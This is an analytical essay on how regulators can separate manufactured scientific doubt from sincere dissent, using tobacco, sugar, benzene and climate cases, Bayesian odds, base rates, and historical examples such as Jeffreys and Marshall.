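A sponsor can also gain from the choice of endpoint, meaning which outcome a study measures and when. Examples include the ladybug experiment that stopped on day seven and a drug trial that measures blood pressure for twelve weeks and ends before strokes could be counted. Tobacco executives on the Center's board picked a separate set of projects. Nearly two thirds dealt with second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than their health. Low exposure readings supported the companies' claim that nobody breathed in enough to be harmed.

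Sponsors can choose which findings to publish. Philip Morris's German laboratory found that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale, and kept the finding private. It did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. Sponsors can also influence the wording of review articles they fund. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traced the drafts of an industry-funded review and found that the review's conclusions about second-hand smoke changed after Philip Morris executives commented on the first draft.

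Publication can distort the record even without a sponsor. Bero reports that studies of passive smoking took about two years longer to appear if their results weren't statistically significant. She uses this to dismiss the tobacco industry's complaint that journals don't publish such studies. Her finding refutes the complaint as stated, but the delay would still make the early evidence of harm look somewhat stronger than it was.

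Sponsors have also tried to change the standards everyone uses. Philip Morris lobbied in Europe for a rule that officials should disregard any study in which exposure less than doubled the risk of disease. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%. Under the proposed rule, officials could not have used that result to justify a smoking ban, however many studies found the same.

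### The sugar industry and dietary fat

The sugar industry's research on fat and heart disease looks similar to the tobacco industry's research on smoking. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, a trade group asked the Harvard nutritionist Mark Hegsted in the 1960s for a review to counter early studies linking sugar to heart disease. The trade group paid him and a colleague the equivalent of $48,000 in 2016 dollars, which they never disclosed. The review attacked the studies that implicated sugar and recommended changing the fat in people's diets instead.

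In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), the historians Johns and Oppenheimer reject the conclusion many people drew and argue that no "smoking gun" exists. By the 1960s many scientists already thought that dietary fat was a likely cause of heart disease, so the sugar industry had no need to invent the idea. Johns and Oppenheimer don't claim that the industry had no influence, but The Verge Today quotes them as seeing "no good reason" to think that paying for one review meaningfully shaped dietary science and policy. Johns adds that the meat and dairy industries, which stood to lose from advice against fat, were also funding research at the time.

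Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues, who had uncovered the payments, replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary instead of the team's peer-reviewed papers. That may be a fair defense of the papers, but the popular version of the story still requires evidence that the money changed what Hegsted thought or what other scientists did.

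The dates favour the historians on what Hegsted himself believed. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the 'Big Sugar' Conspiracy Theory* notes that in 1965, two years before the sugar money, he published an equation relating dietary fat to cholesterol in the blood. The two-year gap is doubtful, since the review came out in 1967 and the industry must have approached him earlier. The foundation is also a libertarian think tank that dislikes food regulation. But anyone can look up the 1965 paper, and he must have done the experiments before he published it. The sugar industry therefore seems to have found a scientist who already blamed fat.

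That doesn't excuse the secrecy. Hegsted may have been sincere in his views on fat and still judged the sugar studies more harshly because he was paid, and his readers couldn't take the fee into account because they didn't know about it.

### Interests on every side

Disqualifying every expert with an interest at stake would leave few. Scientists have careers and reputations invested in their theories. Bero observes that public health groups tend to emphasise harm, just as companies tend to minimise it, and she discloses that the American Cancer Society helped pay for her work. People who write about AI policy have ties too, either to AI companies or to foundations worried about AI.

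Some of these interests depend more than others on reaching a particular answer. A university epidemiologist can build a career on finding that a chemical is dangerous or on showing that fears about it were mistaken. A consultant whose firm sells reassurance to manufacturers can't easily report a danger and keep the client. Ideology can commit a person to one answer as firmly as a contract can, but it doesn't appear in funding statements, so the regulator has to infer it from what the person has said on other subjects.

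A critic with a strong interest in the outcome can still be right. When the US Environmental Protection Agency drafted its report on second-hand smoke, 69 of the 107 submissions it received called the conclusions invalid, and people with tobacco ties had sent 49 of those 69. Bero says the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report, but also that some of the criticisms were valid and that the agency improved the report by answering them.

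Lee's record shows how uneven one interested expert's work can be. In 1986 he and his colleagues pooled the published studies and estimated that passive smoking was associated with about a 30% higher risk of lung cancer. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, put the increase at between 20% and 50%, a range that included his estimate. Doll had helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer and was not an ally of the industry. They did object that Lee mentioned only biases that would exaggerate the risk, when bias could run in either direction. Six years later Lee published a book arguing that the hazard was unproven, and Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that it didn't mention Lee's consultancy.

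Michaels goes too far when he says that reviews by scientists with conflicts of interest "should be discarded", and one of his own stories shows why. When the US National Football League investigated whether a team had deflated its footballs to gain an advantage, it relied on a report by the consulting firm Exponent. John Leonard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the firm had made errors and that nobody had deflated anything. Leonard worked in the accused team's home state, which made him look biased, but he supported a different team. Neither his workplace nor his team loyalty matters much, because other engineers could redo the calculation.

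### A rule for discounting

A regulator can apply the discount in three steps:

1. **Set aside what you can check.** If the argument rests on public data and a calculation that others can repeat, have somebody repeat it. The discount applies only to what you must take on trust, such as which studies an author chose or what he decided not to measure.
2. **Look for replication by people without the tie.** They should have collected their own data or reanalysed the full original data. An industry-funded review that cites industry-funded conference papers adds nothing. If nobody independent has tried, treat the claim as unconfirmed and ask who could test it.
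3. **Ask whether the view came before the money.** A dated paper is good evidence, and a later recollection is weaker.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat is a hard case for the last step. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), he recalls that an early study of his showed no clear link between passive smoking and lung cancer, and that he and his colleagues drew no conclusion because they had too few cases. Much later, he co-wrote a paper that disputed the risk and listed the Center for Indoor Air Research among its sponsors. If a publication from the time of the early study confirms his account, and tobacco money hadn't already supported that work, then the Center's funding wasn't the source of his doubts.

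A conclusion that goes against the funder's interests deserves extra weight. For example, the physicist Richard Muller took money from a foundation with oil interests and then confirmed the warming he had questioned. Someone whose view changes in the funder's favour soon after being paid deserves less trust, unless they can point to new evidence.

If a researcher held a view before taking a company's money, that is better evidence that the researcher is sincere than that the field is divided. A company can fund sincere doubters until their view looks more common than it is. So when the regulator estimates how unsettled a question is, she should count the independent work separately. Of the reviews of passive smoking, 37% found no harm, but the share falls to 13% when reviews by authors with tobacco ties are left out. She should first read the reasons given in the ten independent reviews that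 make up that 13%.

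## Asking what would settle the question

A regulator can learn more by asking a doubter what finding would change his mind, and what he would do then, than by asking only for his current reasons. A scientist who is honestly unsure can often answer, because he has already wondered about it himself. A company that profits from delay has good reason to avoid answering, since the finding it names might turn up. If a finding the doubter named does turn up, the regulator can check whether his claims change.

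### Calls for more research

The most common answer is that the question needs more research. It proves little, because sincere scientists and companies manufacturing doubt both give it.

On 4 January 1954, US tobacco companies and growers' associations responded to reports of cancer in mice with a full-page advertisement. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, an account in the tobacco archive, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and aimed to reach an estimated 43 million people. In the text, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the signers said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and a research committee led by a scientist of national repute, with a board of advisers who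 had no interest in the cigarette industry.

A smoker could reasonably have found this reassuring. But the signers didn't say what would count as proof, when they expected an answer, or what they would do if cigarettes proved harmful, so they could keep funding research indefinitely without breaking their promise.

Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* traces the committee to a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the heads of the biggest tobacco companies and the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton planned the industry's response to the cancer research. The firm then ran the committee from one floor below its own offices. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief doctor, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee changed its name to the Council for Tobacco Research and carried on, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco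 and Society. It closed only after the 1998 settlement, 44 years after the pledge.

The beryllium industry's call for research was more sophisticated. Beryllium is a light metal used in nuclear weapons, and breathing tiny amounts of its dust can cause a sometimes fatal lung disease. Michaels was responsible for safety at the US Department of Energy from 1998 to 2001, when it was replacing a 50-year-old exposure limit. As he recounts in Nieman Reports, the industry hired the consulting firm Exponent, and the resulting papers suggested that skin contact or the size, surface area or number of the particles might matter more than people had thought. The papers conceded that the old limit did not protect workers, but concluded that more research was needed.

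Those were reasonable scientific questions, but once the industry had conceded that the limit was too weak, no answer could have justified keeping it. The research could only have helped officials improve the new limit later. The department agreed that more research is always desirable, cut the permitted exposure by a factor of ten, and left the questions open.

### The benzene study

Benzene, a component of crude oil, causes leukaemia. In 1948 a review that Harvard's school of public health prepared for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, concluded that the only absolutely safe concentration was zero. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023) reports that a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was overseeing a study of oil workers around that time, but had to abandon it years later because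 the companies didn't take part.

In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute published a study of Shanghai workers that linked benzene to diseases besides leukaemia, including non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, at exposures as low as the US legal limit of 1 part per million. The American Petroleum Institute then organised its own Shanghai study, which began in 2001. BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell sponsored it, and its cost grew from $19 million to more than $35 million.

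The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, obtained thousands of pages of internal documents from lawyers who were suing the companies. According to one from 2001, the study was "expected" to provide strong support for a lack of leukaemia risk at the concentrations the general public breathes, establish that the workplace limits at the time created no significant risk, and refute the allegation that benzene can cause non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

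Michaels asks how the API could know the results before the study began. But scientists who apply for grants also write down what they expect to find, and a study without a hypothesis is usually poor. The API's list of expected results is suspicious because it was part of a sales pitch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Companies Distorted the Science about the Dangers of Benzene* quotes a promise of "tremendous economic benefit to the petroleum industry" from lighter regulation and lower litigation costs, which only one answer could deliver. Another document lists a task for the communications committee: "perception needs to be that this is not being done to protect against litigation".

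The scientists involved have a reasonable defence. The companies appointed outside panels of ten scientists and ethicists. Jerry Rice, who chaired the scientific panel and had overseen evaluations at the World Health Organization's cancer agency, said the members would have quit if anybody had tried to tone down their criticism. Otto Wong, one of the two principal investigators, said he had not known of any discussions among the sponsors. But Dow Chemical's scientists raised technical concerns, the company declined to contribute, and its head of epidemiology later testified that it feared the study could "be biased". The sponsors also required industry review of draft papers until 2005, when the other principal investigator, Richard Irons, objected over his first manuscript.

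The results were mixed for the sponsors. In *Recent Benzene Science*, a talk at an oil industry symposium, Schnatter (2011) reported that benzene raised the risk of acute myeloid leukaemia 1.43 times, and that the study found no link with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma as a whole. The leukaemia result doesn't contradict the first item on the list, which concerned the much lower concentrations in ordinary air. The sponsors had hoped for the lymphoma result, but it doesn't disprove a link. Richard Hayes, who led the National Cancer Institute's study, similarly says of disease subtypes that finding no association doesn't show there is no effect.

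Researchers can be trying to find the true answer even when their sponsor wants a particular one, so the 2001 list is better evidence about the API than about Wong or Irons. In 2012 a separate study funded by ExxonMobil found harm below the legal limit, and the company says it responded by halving the exposure it allowed at its own sites, to 0.5 parts per million. The US government's workplace health institute recommends 0.1, so ExxonMobil's limit may still be too high, but the company did act on a result that cost it money.

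### A proposal that could settle something

In 1954, the tobacco companies could have made a better offer without admitting anything, by basing a pledge on a study that was already under way. The American Cancer Society was following nearly 190,000 men to see who died and of what.

| Feature | What the companies offered | What they could have offered |
|---|---|---|
| A stated hypothesis | Research into "all phases" of smoking and health | "Smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer" |
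| A result each side accepts as decisive | "Proof", undefined | Pack-a-day smokers die of lung cancer at three times the rate of non-smokers, or more |
| A deadline | None | The end of 1957 |
| Independent conduct | A committee run by their public relations firm | The cancer society's own count |
| A commitment to act | None | A warning on every packet if the result goes against them |
| A justified cost of waiting | Not mentioned | An estimate of how many people will take up smoking by 1957, and a reason to accept it |

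The threshold of three is only an example. The companies could have argued for five or any other number, as long as they named it before they saw the count. In June 1954, five months after the advertisement, the cancer society's investigators reported that smokers were already dying at clearly higher rates than nonsmokers.

Both sides have to agree that a study's result would be decisive. The API designed its Shanghai study to answer the National Cancer Institute, but nothing suggests that the two agreed on what would settle their disagreement. When the study found no link with lymphoma, each side could keep its own conclusion.

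The harm done by waiting is easy to forget, because the people who ask for the delay seldom suffer it. Research is a good reason to wait only if some possible result would change the decision, and if the harm done in the meantime is smaller than the harm of a mistaken rule. Michaels gives the example of John Snow, who traced a London cholera outbreak to one water pump in 1854 and recommended removing its handle. Scientists identified the bacterium about thirty years later. Officials who insisted on certainty would have left such pumps running all that time, even though removing a handle by mistake would only have made people walk to another pump.

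A regulator can also make delay less profitable by saying in advance how much evidence she needs to act. Miller mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Kirstin Borgerson that companies gain less by manufacturing doubt if action requires less certainty than knowledge does. Companies could still dispute whether the evidence meets the lower standard, but showing that someone is unsure would no longer be enough to delay action.

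### Pre-registration, joint tests and bets

Researchers can bind themselves in advance in several ways, and a company that says it wants an answer can use any of them.

In pre-registration, researchers put their hypothesis, the outcome they will measure and their planned analysis in a public registry before they collect the data. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed any of these after seeing the results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over those decades, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments were compared with.

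Pre-registration doesn't fix a bad design. The industry researcher who tested engineered corn on ladybugs could have registered a seven-day experiment, followed the plan and still missed the deaths on the eighth day. The API's list was not pre-registration, because it was private and did not commit anyone to an analysis.

An adversarial collaboration is a study designed jointly by people who disagree, with the test agreed in advance. Neuroscientists used one to compare two theories of consciousness. One theory places conscious experience mainly in tightly connected regions at the back of the brain, and the other holds that it arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with the front playing a large part. Supporters of each theory agreed beforehand which results would count against it. Scientists from neither camp then recorded brain activity in 256 people and published the results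 in *Nature* in 2025. Some of each theory's predictions held up, but important ones failed for both. Supporters of both theories went on defending them.

Still, each side now has failed predictions on record that it had agreed to, which makes later excuses easier to spot. Researchers who disagree about AI risk have also tried joint studies. A company or its strongest critic could propose one to the other. Refusing is some evidence of insincerity if the refuser also complains that nobody will test the question.

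Bets are quicker. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce. He chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, worth $1,000 in total on paper. After ten years the loser would pay the change in price, adjusted for inflation. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

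The bet had a hypothesis, a deadline and a result that both men accepted, but it didn't change Ehrlich's mind about population. He had reasons besides stubbornness, since a bet settles only the specific question being bet on. Metal prices are a poor measure of environmental damage, and he would have won in many other decades.

Refusing a bet doesn't show much either. Some people dislike gambling, and nobody can collect on a disaster that kills both parties. Accepting a bet also shows little unless the stake matters to the person making it. A tobacco company could have afforded to lose a thousand dollars every week to keep its customers. A promise to print a warning would have cost it far more, so a regulator could have learned far more from that promise.

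### Keeping a dated record

Actors and their critics both forget what evidence the actors said they would accept. The regulator can keep a record with one row for each statement, giving the date and venue, the exact words, the claim they concern, and any evidence the actor said would change its position. When new evidence arrives, she adds it and the actor's response. She should send the actor a copy and invite corrections. If an actor has named no condition, she should ask for one in writing and record the answer, even if it is a refusal.

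The record helps most when someone demands more proof each time their previous demand is met. The tobacco companies did this when they asked for laboratory evidence and then dismissed the tumours in mice. If they had thought mouse experiments couldn't settle the question, they could have said so before the experiments were done.

Some new demands for evidence are fair. Brian Milward, a refrigeration mechanic with a rare leukaemia, sued Rustoleum and 20 other manufacturers in 2007. Their experts argued that no epidemiological study linked his type of leukaemia to benzene. In 2010 Wong reported from the industry's own Shanghai study that Milward's subtype was the one "most strongly related" to benzene. Rustoleum's experts then questioned whether Milward's exposure at work could have caused his illness.

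A court has to decide both whether a chemical can cause a disease and whether it caused this case, so a company that moves from disputing the first point to disputing the second isn't necessarily demanding more proof than before. To judge the company's sincerity, we would want to know whether it conceded the first point once it had the evidence. A company that admits it was wrong about the first point but still doubts the second is behaving differently from one that silently drops its old objection and raises another.

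A study can also turn out to have a flaw that nobody noticed beforehand, and a sincere critic will point it out whichever way the result went.

According to Miller, the philosopher Helen Longino proposed a similar standard, under which dissent becomes inappropriate when dissenters continue without taking criticism into account. De Melo-Martín and others objected that somebody still has to judge whether dissenters have failed to do so. A dated record makes that judgment easier, because the regulator can hold an actor to the condition the actor chose.

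### Richard Muller's temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the evidence for global warming before the Koch foundation funded his research on it. In 2004 he wrote a favourable magazine article about McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of climate reconstructions, as McIntyre recalls in Climate Audit's *First Thoughts on BEST* (2011). Muller later co-founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to check whether faults in the data had exaggerated the warming.

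Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* reports that Berkeley Earth's starting money included $150,000 from a foundation begun by the oil billionaire Charles Koch, which had supported efforts against mainstream climate science. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* lists that foundation and a fund created by Bill Gates among the donors that gave unrestricted grants.

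Muller turned each of the sceptics' complaints into something he could test. In Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, his article for *The New York Times*, he lists the main ones:

- Cities trap heat, so the team repeated the analysis with rural stations only.
- Earlier groups had used fewer than 20% of the available stations, so the team used nearly all of them.
- Some stations were badly placed, so the team analysed good and poor ones separately.
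- Scientists had adjusted the data by hand, so the team automated the adjustments.

None of these problems had unduly biased the result. His public statements moved in steps:

| Date | Venue | Is the land warming? | Are people the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Testimony to Congress | Yes, about as much as other groups had found | |
| October 2011 | *Wall Street Journal* article | Yes | He couldn't say how much |
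| November 2011 | Briefing in Washington | | The human share was "still open" |
| June 2012 | Interview with KQED, a Californian broadcaster | Yes | He expected to agree that people caused most of the recent warming |
| July 2012 | *New York Times* article | Yes | "Almost entirely" |

Muller's record is more reliable than his own descriptions of it. *Scientists Often Pigeonholed by Political Debates* (Curry, 2011) quotes an April 2011 interview in which he declined to call himself a climate sceptic. In June 2012 he told KQED's *Richard Muller* that "I didn't really change my mind" and that he had reached a conclusion he hadn't been sure of before. Six weeks later he called himself a "converted skeptic". In August, in an interview carried by WFSU (2012), he said that a year earlier he might not have known whether there was any global warming, although he had told Congress about the warming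 sixteen months before the interview. None of this looks dishonest, since people tidy up their own stories. But a regulator who relied on the labels could have argued for years about whether Muller had ever been a real sceptic.

Muller had weaker evidence for his last step, attributing the warming to people, than for the earlier ones. He relied mainly on the rise in carbon dioxide, which matched the shape of the temperature curve better than anything else he tried, including solar activity, and he admitted that this didn't prove causation. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had co-written the project's first four papers, declined to work on this one and called the analysis "way oversimplistic". Climate scientists at RealClimate, who had other evidence for the same conclusion, complained that Muller had announced something known for almost two decades.

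Muller changed his mind about the claims he had tested, and gave reasons, but he stayed sceptical where he thought the evidence was poor. In the same article he wrote that nobody could attribute Hurricane Katrina to global warming, and that much of what people blame on climate change is exaggerated or wrong.

The Koch foundation deserves some credit too. Muller said the funders were delighted with results he could defend, and the foundation said that recipients control their findings. A sponsor trying to manufacture doubt would have been foolish to give unrestricted money to someone who might report warming. But the grant is weak evidence about the foundation's other spending, and the foundation had not promised to change its position if Muller found warming.

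Anthony Watts, who runs a sceptical blog, argued that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated the warming. Skeptical Science's *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST* records that on 6 March 2011 he promised to accept "whatever result" the BEST project produced, even one that disproved his premise. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011) reports that within a month, early results showed the usual warming and Watts was promoting a complaint that the project had sought publicity before peer review.

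That is a fair complaint about preliminary results, and Watts could say he had promised to accept only finished ones. But in July 2012, when Muller announced his conclusion, Watts released a paper that no journal had reviewed, again claiming that poor stations had exaggerated the warming. Even if he was deliberately imitating Muller, he had still not kept his promise. Watts also said that sceptics had always conceded some warming, and that the issue was "magnitude, uncertainties, and cause", as Grist quotes him, but the project had measured the magnitude.

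Breaking a promise like this counts against Watts's judgement more than his sincerity. He had spent years on the weather stations, and a person can honestly make a promise without foreseeing how hard it will be to keep.

### A scientist who never moved

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, rejected continental drift in the 1920s. Alfred Wegener, who had proposed it, suggested forces that might push the continents, and Jeffreys correctly calculated that they were far too weak. In the 1960s evidence from the sea floor persuaded most of his colleagues that continents move, but Jeffreys defended his view until he died in 1989. He had studied how earthquake waves die away and how a 14-month wobble in the earth's rotation fades, and he concluded that the rock beneath the continents was too stiff to flow. His mistake was to assume that rock behaves over millions of years much as it does over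 seconds or months.

Judged only by whether his claims changed, Jeffreys looks like a tobacco company. The rest of his conduct looks quite different. He published a specific physical objection where specialists could attack it, and he kept to it instead of finding a new one each time. No company gained from his doubts, and he wasn't asking anybody to put off protecting the public. (Weber, with his gravitational-wave bars, seems to have been stubborn in the same way.)

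Jeffreys was also a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, which gives a rule for how far evidence should move a person. Their new odds on a claim should be their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if a chemical causes cancer as if it doesn't. A toxicologist who thought the chances were even starts with odds of 1 to 1. She should move to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A colleague who gave the claim a 1% chance starts at 1 to 99 and should move to 10 to 99, or about 9%. Both have given the finding the same weight by multiplying their odds by ten, but he still thinks the chemical is probably safe. After a second, independent finding of the same strength he should be at about 50%, and after a third at about 91%.

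Someone who first gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance, perhaps because it seems to break a law of physics, would still be at only about 0.1% after three such findings and about 50% after six. Jeffreys never gave figures like these for continental drift, but a very low starting estimate is one way an honest scientist can remain unconvinced for decades. He could also dispute the strength of the evidence. If he thinks a finding is only twice as likely when the claim is true, it should raise his estimate much less.

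The findings have to be independent, so ten papers that analyse the same data don't count ten times. This explains why Muller and the climate scientists reacted so differently to Berkeley Earth. The climate scientists already trusted the earlier temperature records, so they learned little from another analysis of mostly the same kind of data. Muller had put little weight on those records because he thought bad stations or city heat might have produced the trend. Once he had ruled out such faults, the evidence could change his view a lot.

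A slow response is therefore consistent with good faith, and the regulator should ask a doubter how likely he thought the harm was at the start and how much weight he gives each finding. She should worry if he started at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, and no evidence could change his mind. She should also worry if he applies a double standard. Two equally strong studies should shift the odds by the same factor, whether or not they found harm. No starting belief can explain why a company would dismiss ten studies that found harm and then announce that one equally good, reassuring study has settled the question.

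## Combining the signs into a judgement

A regulator can combine the signs by starting with the odds that the doubt is manufactured and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each sign. This ratio is how many times more often the sign appears in manufactured cases than in sincere ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of sincerity.

Before she calculates anything, she should list her findings on one page, with the best innocent explanation next to each. That explanation is easy to skip when she already dislikes the company. The form below is filled in for an invented company that makes an industrial solvent. At the top she would write the claim in dispute ("breathing the solvent at work damages the liver"), the date, and the decision that depends on it.

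| Question | Evidence found | Innocent explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the doubt exceed the real uncertainty? | The company says nobody knows. Four of five independent studies found damage | The fifth study was the largest | High |
| Do its statements differ between venues? | Its chemists reported damage in a journal. A year later its spokesman told a hearing that the question was open | A worker had sued, so lawyers vetted the testimony | High, since both texts are public |
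| Does money explain the claim? | An outside toxicologist backed the company at the hearing and didn't mention his fee | The committee never asked about fees | Medium, since only a court filing mentions the fee |
| Has it said what would settle the question? | It ignored two written requests | Its lawyers told it to put nothing in writing | High |
| Do its claims change with the evidence? | No new study has appeared since its first statement | It has had nothing to respond to | Too early to say |

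"Confidence" means how sure she is of the facts, however bad they look. If she is only half sure that a leaked memo is genuine, she should move its ratio towards 1. If the doubt doesn't exceed the real uncertainty, she can stop after the first row. Otherwise she should send the company the page, since there may be an innocent explanation she hasn't thought of.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that of the companies whose public doubts go beyond what specialists share, 20% are manufacturing them. The odds are then 1 to 4. The regulator gives the conflicting testimony a likelihood ratio of 4, the refusal to name a condition a ratio of 3, and the undisclosed fee a ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by 24, which makes them 24 to 4, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

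Multiplying like this is valid only if the signs are independent, and two of these probably aren't. The lawsuit could explain both the vague testimony and the ignored letters, and it would have made a sincere company cautious too. Given that, she might decide that those two signs together multiply the odds by only 3, which is less than she first gave the testimony alone. With the fee included, the signs multiply the odds by 6, bringing them to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

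The starting figure matters as much as the signs do:

| Starting probability | Signs independent (× 24) | Two signs share a cause (× 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 60% |
| 5% | 56% | 24% |

One completed form can therefore support any figure from 24% to 86%. The regulator should report the whole range, because reporting only 86% would hide the two guesses that produced it.

She should also include evidence in the company's favour. If it had once published a study that cost it sales, and she gave that a ratio of one third, the 86% would fall to 67%.

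Nobody has measured the ratios. Even the sevenfold gap that Barnes and Bero found is between authors with and without tobacco ties, not between manufactured and sincere doubt. Since the regulator has to guess the ratios, she should write them down before she looks at the actor. Otherwise she will be tempted to choose ones that give the answer she expects.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of manufactured cases among the cases being judged. When it is low, even a good test produces many false accusations.

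Suppose a regulator judges 100 dissenters, 10 of whom are manufacturing doubt. Her test catches 80% of the manufactured cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the sincere ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sincere | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

She flags 17 people and is right about 8 of them. More than half of her accusations are false, although the test sounds accurate.

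If 50 of the 100 had been manufacturing doubt, she would have flagged 45 people and been right about 40. If only one had been, she would have flagged about 11, 10 of them sincere. The form is therefore more useful for judging companies that defend their own products than everybody who disagrees with a consensus.

### Do people who use such checklists agree?

Nobody seems to have measured whether two people filling in a form like this about the same actor reach the same verdict, or how often the verdict is right. Researchers have studied the easier task of identifying what a text contains.

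In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) had four people label 958 social media claims about climate change, using a codebook of 27 denial narratives. All four agreed on 66.6% of the claims, but most claims contained no denial, which inflates that figure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651 for the 27 narratives, just below the 0.667 that content analysts usually require, and 0.697 when the labels were only five broad groups.

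People find doubt especially hard to label. In *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), three experts read 200 articles by a language model that had been asked to write both propaganda and ordinary articles. They agreed well on which articles were propaganda (alpha 0.83), but only moderately on whether an article used "doubt", meaning that it questioned somebody's credibility. The software's labels for doubt matched the experts' so poorly that the researchers left doubt out of the rest of the study.

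In *Missci* (2024), people tried to name the fallacy in arguments that misuse scientific papers, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.520. On average, one person found 72.5% of the faulty steps that the group found together, which is a good reason to have two people fill in the form separately.

Software can now do some of this work. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) describes a model that scores 0.73 on a scale where 1 means it found every fallacy and raised no false alarms. But honest people also cherry-pick, so a program that detects cherry-picking hasn't detected a motive.

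Another approach is to teach the public to recognise the methods of manufactured doubt. Goldberg and Vandenberg support this in *The science of spin*, though they admit that the methods let interested parties stay hidden. In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, some participants read misinformation about climate change after reading a warning about the tactic of using non-experts to cast doubt on a consensus. None of the four groups read sincere dissent from a real expert, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning also makes people suspicious of honest dissenters.

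Researchers could test the form fairly cheaply by collecting old disputes in which court documents or later events have revealed who was sincere, changing the names, and giving assessors only what was public at the time. The disputes would have to concern obscure products, because everyone would recognise cigarettes even with the names changed. Until somebody does this, the 80% and 90% in the example are only hoped-for figures.

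### Marshall and Warren

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in patients' stomach samples. Doctors at the time blamed ulcers on acid. Barry Marshall, a trainee, joined Warren in 1981, and the next year they examined 100 patients. All 13 who had duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach, had the bacteria.

The Australian society of gastroenterologists refused to let Barry Marshall and Robin Warren present their work on stomach bacteria at its annual meeting. As Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory recount in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2005), *The Lancet* received the full paper in January 1984, and its editor couldn't find reviewers who agreed it was important, but he published it that June anyway.

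Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria. In the Australian Academy of Science's interview *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, he says that if nothing had happened, he would probably have been wrong and would have gone into ordinary practice. He began vomiting within days, and on the tenth day a biopsy showed an inflamed stomach. He recovered before an ulcer could form, so this didn't prove that the bacteria cause ulcers. Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) calls the mid-1980s evidence on ulcers "meager". Better evidence came from a trial Marshall and his colleagues ran from 1985 to 1987, in which ulcers healed in 92% of patients who were free of the bacteria and in 61% of those who still had them. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

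Marshall would have looked suspicious on a crude checklist. He contradicted nearly all the specialists and wasn't one himself. Companies that made antibiotics gave him small sums, and Pfizer helped to pay for the trial. According to Thagard, conference talks that pushed the theory without good experiments also annoyed gastroenterologists. But Marshall ran a test that could have ended his own project.

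Suppose 10% of such dissenters are insincere, the money and the overconfident talks each double the odds that Marshall was insincere, and his self-experiment cuts those odds to a tenth. These invented figures give a probability of about 4% that he was insincere. Counting signs would have put two against him and one in his favour.

His critics look sincere too. They argued that people with ulcers might be prone to catching the bacteria, which fitted the 1982 results equally well. They also objected that the doctors in early trials knew who was getting the real treatment. According to Marshall, a trial in Austria that hid this from the doctors settled the matter, and the US panel met a year later.

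The makers of ulcer drugs are harder to judge. Marshall says they did "all kinds of other research" to show that bacteria weren't the cause, because a cure would have left them without customers. Thagard says they "mounted no resistance". Neither cites internal documents, and honest sceptics also try to disprove new theories, so the verdict on the companies has to be "undetermined".

Nobody silenced Marshall and Warren completely, but they were unusually stubborn and had a determined editor. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) describe how an earlier generation of researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation prematurely in the middle of the twentieth century. As a result, patients went through decades of treatment that didn't cure them.

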